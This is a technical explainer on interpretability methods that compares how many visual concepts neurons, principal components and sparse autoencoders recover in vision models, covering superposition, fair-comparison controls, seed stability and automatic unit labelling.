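# Comparing how many concepts neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoders recover in vision models

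## The three bases and what counts as a concept

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and computes an output, such as a class label or a list of numbers that another program can use to search a photo collection. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called its activation, for the image or for each small patch of it. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what such networks compute, search the activations for visual concepts, which are properties such as "striped" or "dog snout" that an image or a region of it has or lacks. They usually pick a direction in the space of activations, collect the images that score highest along it and look for what those images have in common.

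The concepts found in a layer depend on which directions are examined. Using the layer's own coordinates, its neurons, takes the least computation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, replaces the neurons with the directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the activations, replaces the neurons with a much larger set of directions and uses only a few of them for any one input. On the same layer and the same images, these choices give three different lists of concepts. The lists are hard to compare, partly because one can be better than another in several unrelated ways.

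### Activations as a matrix

Running n inputs through a layer that produces d numbers per input gives an activation matrix A with n rows and d columns. Each row can stand for a whole image or for one patch. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a method can locate a concept within an image if it works on the network's feature maps position by position, but not if it works after the network has averaged over positions. With one row per patch, a thousand images of 256 patches each give 256,000 rows, and "dog snout" may be present in only a handful of rows per image.

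Fel and colleagues fit most concept-finding methods into one formula:

A ≈ UVᵀ

V has d rows and k columns, and each column is one direction. U has n rows and k columns and records how much of each direction goes into each activation. The methods all minimise the squared difference ‖A − UVᵀ‖², but under different constraints.

For neurons, V is the identity matrix and U is A itself, so there is nothing to minimise. The value of neuron j on an activation a is the coordinate aⱼ. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a coordinate is worth studying on its own only if something in the architecture singles it out, typically an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time. They call such a basis privileged. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that its layers read from and write to, has no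 privileged basis. One could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different "neurons". Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether neuron axes are any better than randomly rotated ones.

PCA starts by subtracting the mean activation μ from every row. The covariance matrix is then

C = (1/n) Σ (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ

and the first principal component is the unit vector v that makes vᵀCv, the variance of the activations along v, as large as possible. Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones, which in the common formula is the constraint VᵀV = I. The value of a component on an activation is (a − μ)·v. It can be positive or negative, so each component has two poles, and the images at one pole need not have anything to do with those at the other.

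There are at most d components, and keeping them all only rotates the data. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other k directions rebuild the centred activations with less squared error than the top k components. However, PCA may miss a concept that appears in every image, because such a concept contributes no variance. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head in a set where every image shows one.

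An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe, they are

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc))

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix with M rows and adds an offset, which gives M numbers. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The result, z, is the code, and its entries are the latents. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, one column per latent. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖â − a‖². Instead of TopK, an older version adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z, so that a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

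If the encoder and decoder were linear and the code short, PCA would minimise this loss, as Peng and colleagues note. A sparse autoencoder differs from PCA because its code is long and mostly zeros. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the usual length as twice to over a hundred times the activation dimension, or about 1,500 to more than 76,000 latents for a layer of 768 numbers. The rationale is that a large set of images contains many concepts, while any single image contains few.

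Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas an SAE's encoder predicts the code in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) notes that this prediction can be worse than the best code. So when a latent doesn't activate on an image that plainly shows its concept, the cause may be the encoder rather than the latent's direction.

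Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) minimises the same error ‖A − UVᵀ‖ but allows no negative entries in U or V, so it can add parts together but not cancel one against another. It requires activations without negative values, such as those after a ReLU. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) preferred NMF to SAEs for a study with 481 human participants because it respects that restriction and is less sensitive to training settings.

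### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This is the main reason to look beyond neurons. It may be explained by superposition, where a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

Suppose the layer stores three concepts, "striped", "dog snout" and "wheel", as unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are 120 degrees apart. The vector w₁ is at 45 degrees to the axis of neuron 1. Activations may be negative. Every image contains exactly one of the concepts, and each concept is equally common. The table gives the values of the two neurons and of three latents whose directions are w₁, w₂ and w₃.

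| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog snout | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wheel | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds positively to stripes and wheels, and neuron 2 to stripes and dog snouts, so neither responds positively to only one concept.

PCA does not help. The three vectors sum to zero, so the mean activation is zero, and the covariance is

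C = ⅓(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ) = ½ I

This is a case of a general result that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use for evenly spread vectors in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The sum of the wᵢwᵢᵀ equals the identity matrix multiplied by the ratio of vectors to dimensions, which is 3/2 here. Dividing by three gives ½ times the identity matrix, so the variance is ½ in every direction. PCA therefore has no preferred direction, and which pair of perpendicular axes it returns depends on chance variation in the sample.

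Some pairs of axes would recover the concepts rather well. If one axis lies along w₁, "striped" is the only concept at that axis's positive pole, and "dog snout" and "wheel" fall at opposite poles of the other axis. An analyst who counted poles would find all three concepts. But nothing in the covariance favours this rotation over the thousands of worse ones.

A sparse dictionary, meaning a set of directions ("atoms") of which only a few combine for each input, does have a reason to choose. Allow it three atoms, non-negative weights and one active atom per image. It can rebuild all three activations exactly only if each atom points along one of them, so exact reconstruction picks out the right directions. Reading the concepts back is easy as well. For an image with stripes, the products of the activation with w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU deletes the two negative numbers. (Strict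 NMF could not run on this layer, since the activations contain negative values; the sparse code is non-negative, the atoms are not.)

All of this depends on the concepts appearing one at a time. If stripes and a dog snout appear together, the same simple readout still identifies both but gives each a value of ½ instead of 1. If all three concepts appear at equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as for an image with none of them, and Shi and colleagues stress that no decoder can tell the two apart.

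Trained networks do arrange concepts like this in toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best layout is the equilateral triangle of the example. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

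Evidence from real vision models is less direct. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave a vision transformer images of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and found that the activations for the first two images added up to roughly the activations for the third. The same was true of photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. Across ten further examples, the effect was significant in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Sparse dictionaries need this additivity because they reconstruct activations by summing. But concepts at right angles add up just as well, so the result does not show that the layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

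A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. If two concepts lie exactly on two neurons and the layer is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for defining superposition in terms of directions, because rotation doesn't change the angles between them. They also describe work on networks with spare capacity, where random initialisation happened to place several features on one neuron and regularisation kept them there. The distinction matters when comparing bases because PCA can undo mixing caused by rotation alone, provided the concepts differ in variance and are uncorrelated. Under superposition, there are more concepts than axes, so PCA has to rely on the poles of its components happening to match concepts.

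### Concepts that vary by degree

The triangle example favours sparse dictionaries by construction, so a fair comparison also needs an example that suits PCA, such as brightness. Suppose that a photograph's activation moves along a straight line as the photograph goes from dark to bright, and that nothing else varies. One principal component captures all of this variation. One SAE latent can too, provided the SAE's offset sits at the dark end, so that the code never has to be negative. If the offset sits in the middle, the SAE needs two latents, one for brighter than average and one for darker.

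The gap widens when the activation follows a curved path. If it moves evenly along a quarter of a unit circle, from −45 to 45 degrees, the first principal component still explains 96% of the variance and leaves a mean squared error of about 0.008. A dictionary with no offset and one active atom per image leaves an error of 0.18 with one atom and 0.02 with three, at −30, 0 and 30 degrees. It needs about five atoms to match the single component. Training for reconstruction will therefore tend to split brightness into several atoms ("dark", "medium", "bright"), even though it is a single underlying factor.

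Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study this behaviour, which they call tiling, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold here is a curved surface of few dimensions along which a concept varies. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the whole surface. In synthetic data, with manifolds in 128 dimensions and a dictionary of 512 atoms, SAEs came closest to this when about four latents were active at a time, the number needed to represent the data. With fewer active latents, the manifold was split across unrelated latents. With more, many redundant latents fired at every point and each became less specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Their evidence from a real network comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model in which quantities such as age, temperature and colour trace smooth curves. The same problems plausibly affect visual factors, but this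 is an inference.

Vision SAEs break concepts up in a different way. On DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, Mencattini and colleagues found single concepts spread over several latents, with neighbouring patches of one region assigned to different latents and holes in the map where the object should be. They trace part of the problem to the training loss, which is a sum over separate patches. Shuffling an image's patches does not change the loss, so it does not reward a latent for covering a connected region of lawn rather than scattered bits of it.

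Elhage and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for when each approach has the advantage. In a toy network, the solution moves closer to PCA as features become more correlated, and closer to superposition as they become sparser. For example, when two features nearly always occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum, (a + b)/√2, which is their principal component. A layer trained on photographs presumably contains both correlated features, such as fur and ears, and rare ones, such as zebras, so there is no reason to expect one basis to suit the whole layer.

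### What the lists measure

A unit (a neuron, one pole of a component, or a latent) yields a number. Peng and colleagues define a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a quality that the input has or lacks and that someone can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. Brightness does not fit this definition of a concept well, since an image does not simply have it or lack it. An analyst has to divide it into categories such as "bright" and "dark" before counting, and the choice of categories can change the count. An SAE with latents for dark, medium and bright scenes counts as recovering three concepts, while a principal component that measures brightness perfectly counts as recovering one, or two if both poles count.

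Requiring a description in words also excludes properties that a model might use but nobody has yet recognised. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues hesitated to define features as properties that people understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. That may be the better definition in principle, but analysts can't use it to count features. Published comparisons mostly count nameable concepts, which gives a basis no credit for separating properties that have no name.

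Even with concepts settled, four questions remain, and a good answer to one says little about the others.

The usual measure of how many concepts a basis yields is the unique-concept count, the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches above a stated threshold. A dictionary of 76,000 latents has far more chances to match a concept than a set of 768 neurons.

Concepts vary in specificity, with "Siamese cat" being narrower than "animal". A basis can produce many broad concepts or a few narrow ones. Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad latents into narrower ones (feature splitting), so the number and specificity of concepts can rise together for reasons that have little to do with the vision model.

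Colin and colleagues measure how easily people recognise a unit's concept, which they call visual coherence. They test whether people can pick up the common pattern in the images that most activate the unit and then find it in new images. People don't have to name the pattern, so a texture without an English word can score very well and never appear in a count of named concepts.

In the two-neuron layer, any pair of perpendicular axes explains all the variance, including pairs that mix every concept. The three-atom dictionary also explains all of it, so explained variance cannot distinguish between these bases.

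Real layers give more extreme cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single principal component accounts for 96.2% of the variance in DINOv2-base's patch activations. This does not mean that the layer holds only one concept. With registers, which are extra tokens added to the transformer's input, the share falls to about 4%. The dominant direction also makes SAE reconstructions look better. The SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the part that the paper separates out as content.

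Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and K-means clustering, but not SAEs, on the last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. On ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error, at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and K-means at 0.66. The ranking reversed for stability. When they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and matched the resulting directions, the instability scores were 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means. On these figures, PCA is the best choice for summarizing the activations faithfully, but not for finding the same concepts each time.

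The word "unique" is also ambiguous. It can mean distinct within one basis, as in the unique-concept count, or found in one basis and missing from the others. Suppose the units of an SAE match "dog", "dog", "stripes" and "wheel", and those of PCA match "dog" and "sky". The SAE has three distinct concepts, two of them exclusive to it, and PCA has two, one of them exclusive. The exclusive counts are more fragile because they also depend on what the other bases fail to match. If a principal component responds to stripes but falls just short of the threshold, "stripes" counts as exclusive to the SAE.

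## Choosing the units to compare

Before labelling any units, an analyst has to choose a layer, decide whether to compute each unit's value per patch or per image, and set the number of units allowed from each basis. All three choices affect the number of concepts found, and some favour one basis over another.

### The layer and the meaning of "neuron"

In a convolutional network, a neuron usually means a channel, which is the output of one filter at every position of the image, typically followed by a ReLU. ResNet50 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer. In a transformer, the candidates include the coordinates of the residual stream and the hidden units in each block's feed-forward part. The feed-forward part expands the activation into a longer vector of hidden units, applies an activation function to each one separately, and projects the result back to the original length.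 This makes the hidden units a privileged basis, unlike the residual-stream coordinates. In the common "base" size of vision transformer, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and each feed-forward part has 3,072 hidden units.

Papers use the word "neuron" for both the hidden units and the outputs of a feed-forward layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the 768 feed-forward outputs in each of the 12 blocks of four vision transformers. The model adds these outputs to the residual stream after a projection, without applying an activation function to each one. Each block has four times as many hidden units. Because an activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, there is a better reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. But comparing hidden units with SAE latents from the residual stream would change both the activations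 and the basis, so a difference in the results could come from either. A fair comparison takes neurons, principal components and SAE latents from the same activation matrix.

The four models had the same architecture but were trained differently. One was an ordinary classifier, and the others were DINOv2, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images). Dorszewski and colleagues used an automatic labelling method with about 113,000 images and a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words. They found fewer than 100 different concepts in early layers and around twice as many in late ones. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The order was much the same in ResNet50.

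The count rose because labels were repeated less. In the first layer of the classifier, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas a label in a late layer usually appeared only once or twice. The number of labelled neurons hardly varied, because the method kept only those that scored above their own layer's average. This left roughly 310 to 330 per layer, however well or badly the labels fitted. With one fixed cutoff for all models, DINOv2 would have had more concepts than the others, since its average score was about 0.21 against 0.17.

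Comparing bases in an early layer therefore largely means comparing how they divide up colours, and the result may not hold for a late layer. The version of the model also matters, because the number of different concepts in late layers generally fell when the same researchers retrained the models to classify bird species or blood cells.

### Whole images or patches

A vision transformer produces one activation per patch and often one for a class token, which summarises the whole image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) say in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that most vision SAEs have been trained on whole-image activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, instead trained theirs on randomly sampled patch activations from the residual streams of CLIP and DINOv2.

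Many labelling methods need one number per image, so an analyst who works with patches has to pool their values. For example, a latent might have the value 8 on the four patches of an image that show a dog's snout and 0 on the other 252. On a second image, without a dog, it might have the value 0.2 on all 256 patches. The maximum ranks the first image higher (8 to 0.2), but the mean ranks the second higher (0.2 to 0.125), as does the sum. Maximum pooling suits small objects, while the mean and the sum suit textures and backgrounds.

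Whether patches are averaged before or after computing a unit's value matters only for sparse autoencoder latents. Neurons and principal components are linear functions of the activations, so both orders give the same number. Latents pass through a ReLU, which isn't linear, so the results can differ. If a latent's values before the ReLU are 3 on one patch and −3 on another, applying the ReLU first and then averaging gives 1.5, but averaging first gives 0.

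Maximum pooling finds only the positive pole of a signed component, so the analyst has to flip the sign and take a second maximum to find the negative one. It also adds more noise to dense units than to sparse ones. A neuron has some activation on every patch, and the largest of 256 independent, normally distributed values is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean even if the image contains nothing relevant. The real figure is lower because neighbouring patches resemble each other. If a sparse latent stays at zero on every patch, its maximum is also zero, so pooling adds no noise.

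Chiaburu and colleagues averaged the patch activations where a model provided no summary token, but took the maximum of the SAE codes. That was reasonable for evaluating SAEs, but using both rules to compare neurons with SAE latents would give the latents an advantage on small objects.

They also found that their patch SAEs had much lower monosemanticity scores than the whole-image SAEs of an earlier paper. This score is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The patch SAEs scored between 0.0004 and 0.106, and the whole-image SAEs scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The two sets of SAEs came from different experiments, so the use of patches may not be the only cause of the gap. The low scores don't seem to result from too many latents being active. About half the latents were active at once in their plainest SAEs, but the sparsest design, with under 1% active, scored even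 lower. A score based on whole images may be a poor measure of patch latents, since two photographs can both contain a bicycle wheel but otherwise look different.

### How many units each basis has

A layer with d = 768 numbers has 768 neurons and at most 768 principal components. Each component has two poles, which an analyst can treat as separate units:

p⁺ = max(0, (a − μ)·v)

p⁻ = max(0, −(a − μ)·v)

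Splitting each principal component into a positive and a negative pole gives up to 1,536 units. Neurons can be split the same way where their values can be negative, as in the residual stream. Counting two poles for each component but only one for each neuron gives PCA twice as many chances to match a concept. After a ReLU, a neuron has only one pole unless the analyst subtracts its mean.

The designer of an SAE chooses how many latents it has. Stevens and colleagues used SAEs with 24,576 latents, or 32 for every coordinate of the layer. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) mostly used five per coordinate, or 3,840 for DINOv2.

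A larger dictionary does not always come closer to what the model uses. Fel and colleagues took the weight vector of each class in a classifier's final layer and measured its cosine similarity with the nearest atom, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a standard TopK SAE on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the average stayed at about 0.17 as the dictionary grew from 512 atoms to 32,000. On a vision transformer it rose from 0.13 to 0.29. Some increase is likely by chance alone, because the nearest atom tends to be closer when there are more atoms.

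Some latents never activate. Researchers call these latents dead, but they use different criteria to identify them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as dead if it activates on fewer than one input in a million. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) classifies latents without using input data, counting a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

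The number of activations a latent needs to pass a frequency cutoff depends on the number of inputs. A cutoff of one in a million requires about 13 activations across 50,000 images of 256 patches each, but only one across 1,000 such images. A latent that was active during training may also never activate on the images used for labelling. Dead latents cannot legitimately match a concept, but a program that always returns the best-scoring word will label them anyway. They also lower any average over all units, so researchers should report how many there were and remove them before sampling.

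### Three ways to equalise

The simplest way to correct for unequal numbers of units is to compare the same number from every basis. This puts a large SAE at a disadvantage. A random sample of 768 latents from 24,576 has about a 3% chance of including a concept's latent if the concept has exactly one, and a 27% chance of including at least one if the concept has ten. The sample therefore over-represents concepts that the SAE stores redundantly. Training a new SAE with only 768 latents avoids the sampling problem but gives up the large number of latents that was the reason for using an SAE.

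How the analyst selects the units matters as much as how many there are. Taking the top 50 components by variance and 50 random latents compares the highest-ranked units of one method with a random sample from the other. The top components explain more of the variance in the activations than any other 50 directions could, while 50 random latents make up 0.2% of the dictionary and may include many that rarely activate. This mismatch does not necessarily favour PCA, because a component can have enormous variance and no recognisable meaning, like the one that dominates DINOv2's patch activations. A like-for-like comparison would draw both at random or rank both by the same criterion, such as how much the reconstruction error grows when a unit is removed. Ranking latents that way favours frequent concepts, which are probably broad.

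Another option is to match the bases on reconstruction error, but this favours the SAE in any count of concepts because PCA usually has far fewer units at equal error. The reconstructions of an SAE with M latents lie in the span of its M decoder columns, shifted by its offset. PCA gives the lowest error of any subspace of a given dimension, so its top M components do at least as well, and all d components leave no error. PCA therefore reaches the SAE's error with no more components than the SAE has latents, and usually with far fewer. If the analyst reports concepts per unit instead, having fewer units becomes an advantage for PCA.

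SAEs with equal reconstruction error can also differ widely in how many concepts they find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most common ones. If narrow concepts such as "Siamese cat" are also rare, training for reconstruction makes SAEs less likely to find them. However, the artificial directions were active independently of each other, unlike concepts in photographs.

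The most informative option is to plot the number of distinct concepts against the number of units for every basis. The rarefaction formula from ecology gives the expected number of concepts in a random subset of any size. The curves show whether one basis recovers the most concepts at every number of units or the lines cross, without favoring one in advance. PCA's curve stops at 2d poles, while the SAE's continues. Subsets of one large SAE dictionary don't show what a smaller SAE would have found, because a smaller SAE would have learned broader latents.

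### Controls

Each basis also needs to be compared with a control that there is no special reason to expect to contain concepts. For neurons, the natural control is a random rotation. The analyst multiplies A by a random d × d matrix Q with QᵀQ = I and labels the columns of AQ as though they were neurons. The rotation preserves the total variance and every distance between activations, so it changes only the axes. If the rotated axes match as many concepts as the neurons do, the neuron axes have no advantage. Rotation turns non-negative activations into signed ones, so here too the analyst needs to treat poles the same way for the neurons and the rotated axes.

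This control is uninformative for PCA and SAEs. Principal components rotate with the data, so their values stay the same. An SAE can absorb the rotation into its weights. If the rotation turns each activation, written as a column vector a, into Qᵀa, then replacing W_enc with W_enc Q and rotating the decoder and the offset to match yields exactly the same codes.

The control for a large dictionary is an equally large set of random directions, which shows how many concepts match merely because there are so many units to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues tested a version of this control on language models, mainly using SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 12th layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the decoder stayed at its random starting values throughout training, and in another, the encoder did. In a third, "soft-frozen" SAE, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of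 at least 0.8 with their starting point. The table gives results for one SAE design with about 160 active latents per input. Probing accuracy is how often the single best latent correctly predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
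|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that good scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

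The soft-frozen SAE can still learn directions that partly match concepts. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The frozen decoder is also an imperfect control for labelling, because labels depend on which inputs activate a latent, and the trained encoder determines that. The frozen encoder comes closest to random directions. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that predicted activations with more than 70% accuracy. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

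The probing result is the most relevant to counting concepts. When the test used only the best latent for each concept, a random encoder with tens of thousands of latents scored within 0.08 of the trained SAE. A unique-concept count uses the best match in the same way, so a large random dictionary could score well on it too.

For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs from four layers of CLIP with untrained copies only by eye, looking at the images that activated rarely active latents. Some of the trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They gave no scores, so the size of the chance effect in vision models is still unknown.

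An untrained network is a control for the model itself because it shows which concepts an analyst would find even if the model had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap was clearer for smaller models. When the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every word, the scores fell to near chance.

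Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words) at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that a random network may preserve it. Photographs also have simple structure, so an untrained vision model could plausibly produce units for "green" or "striped", but probably not for "Siamese cat". If so, controlling for an untrained model would lower the concept count more in early layers than in late ones.

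### SAEs trained from different seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same DINOv2 activations four times, changing only the seed. To compare two dictionaries D and D′ with n atoms of length 1 each, they paired every atom in one with an atom in the other so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

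stability = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σ Dᵢ·D′_π(i)

Identical dictionaries score 1. The table shows the results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that allow negative activations. JumpReLU is an SAE design in which each latent has its own activation threshold. The archetypal SAE is the paper's proposal.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
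| SAE with sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean, to a first approximation, that half the concepts stayed the same and half were replaced by new ones at right angles to the old. But the score is an average, and it would be the same if every atom had moved by about 57 degrees. Reporting the share of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does, would distinguish the two cases.

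The archetypal SAE gets its stability by requiring each atom to be a weighted average of 32,000 typical activations, found by K-means clustering. The relaxed version allows a small deviation. Part of the improvement may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, the matrix of weights starts as the identity, so each atom begins at one of the typical activations, and runs that share those activations start with the same atoms whatever the seed. *Ablating archetypes* (2026), a paper cited in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), calls the stability "an artifact of initialization and metric design" in its title. The atoms of the relaxed archetypal SAE are also much closer together than those of the TopK SAE, which raises the cosine similarity between any two of them, matched or not.

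Unstable latents may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the reconstruction. The others have little effect individually and respond mainly to rare "surface-form triggers", a term that fits text better than images. As a group, however, they lie in low-dimensional regions that recur across seeds, and each run divides such a region along different axes. Two SAEs could therefore both find a region for dog faces but divide it into different latents.

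Latents with similar directions can still differ in their effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* also checks whether removing one latent of a matched pair changes the network's output in the same way as removing the other. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this check rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so agreement between seeds also depends on the layer.

SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different concepts. The total number of concepts may be fairly steady, but any claim that only the SAE recovers a particular concept needs to be checked across several seeds. An exact PCA gives the same components every time it is run on the same images, apart from arbitrary signs and ties. Changing the images is a harder test for PCA, which did worse than NMF and K-means in the earlier experiment on ResNet50. Fel and colleagues saw a similar instability in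 SAEs when they changed 5% or 10% of the data, so a fair test would vary both the seed and the images.

### What each SAE design can find

The choice of SAE also matters. When all 3,200 directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits active latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered three. On Gemma, TopK showed no comparable advantage over its frozen versions, so the ranking of designs may not carry over to real models.

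*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) gives a geometric reason for such differences, based on the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. For a TopK SAE, the region is a set of pyramids with their points at the origin, because a latent is active only when its value is among the k largest. Concepts then have to differ in angle for a latent to isolate them.

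Suppose a layer represents small, medium and large objects by activations of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction. A single flat boundary can separate the small objects or the large ones from the rest, but not the medium ones. A TopK SAE without offsets can't isolate the medium objects either, because making an activation longer doesn't change which latents are largest, so all three sizes activate the same ones.

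TopK is also limited because it allows the same number of active latents for every input, while concepts can differ in how many dimensions they occupy. In language models, for example, the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of active latents. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems, and report that it finds concepts the other designs miss. If a ReLU SAE has no latent for "medium", the layer may still represent medium-sized objects in a region that no single ReLU latent can pick out.

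## Giving each unit a label

A label links a unit to a named concept. People can label a few dozen units by hand, but comparisons between bases involve thousands, so researchers usually have a program score every word in a fixed vocabulary against the unit and keep the highest-scoring one. The scoring method limits which bases they can compare, and the choice of vocabulary can affect which basis appears to have more concepts.

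### Annotated regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched the channels of convolutional networks to regions that people had outlined in photographs. They merged five annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, and scored each channel against 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

For each unit k, they find the value T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the value is at least T_k. This gives a mask M_k. They compare it with L_c, the mask of pixels that carry the label c, by dividing the overlap by the combined area:

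IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

IoU stands for intersection over union, and the sums run over all images with at least one label of the same category as c. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels. If 4,000 pixels show dogs and 600 of them lie inside the mask, the IoU for "dog" is 600/4,400, or 0.14. If 800 pixels show snouts and 500 lie inside the mask, the IoU for "snout" is 500/1,300, or 0.38, so the label is "snout".

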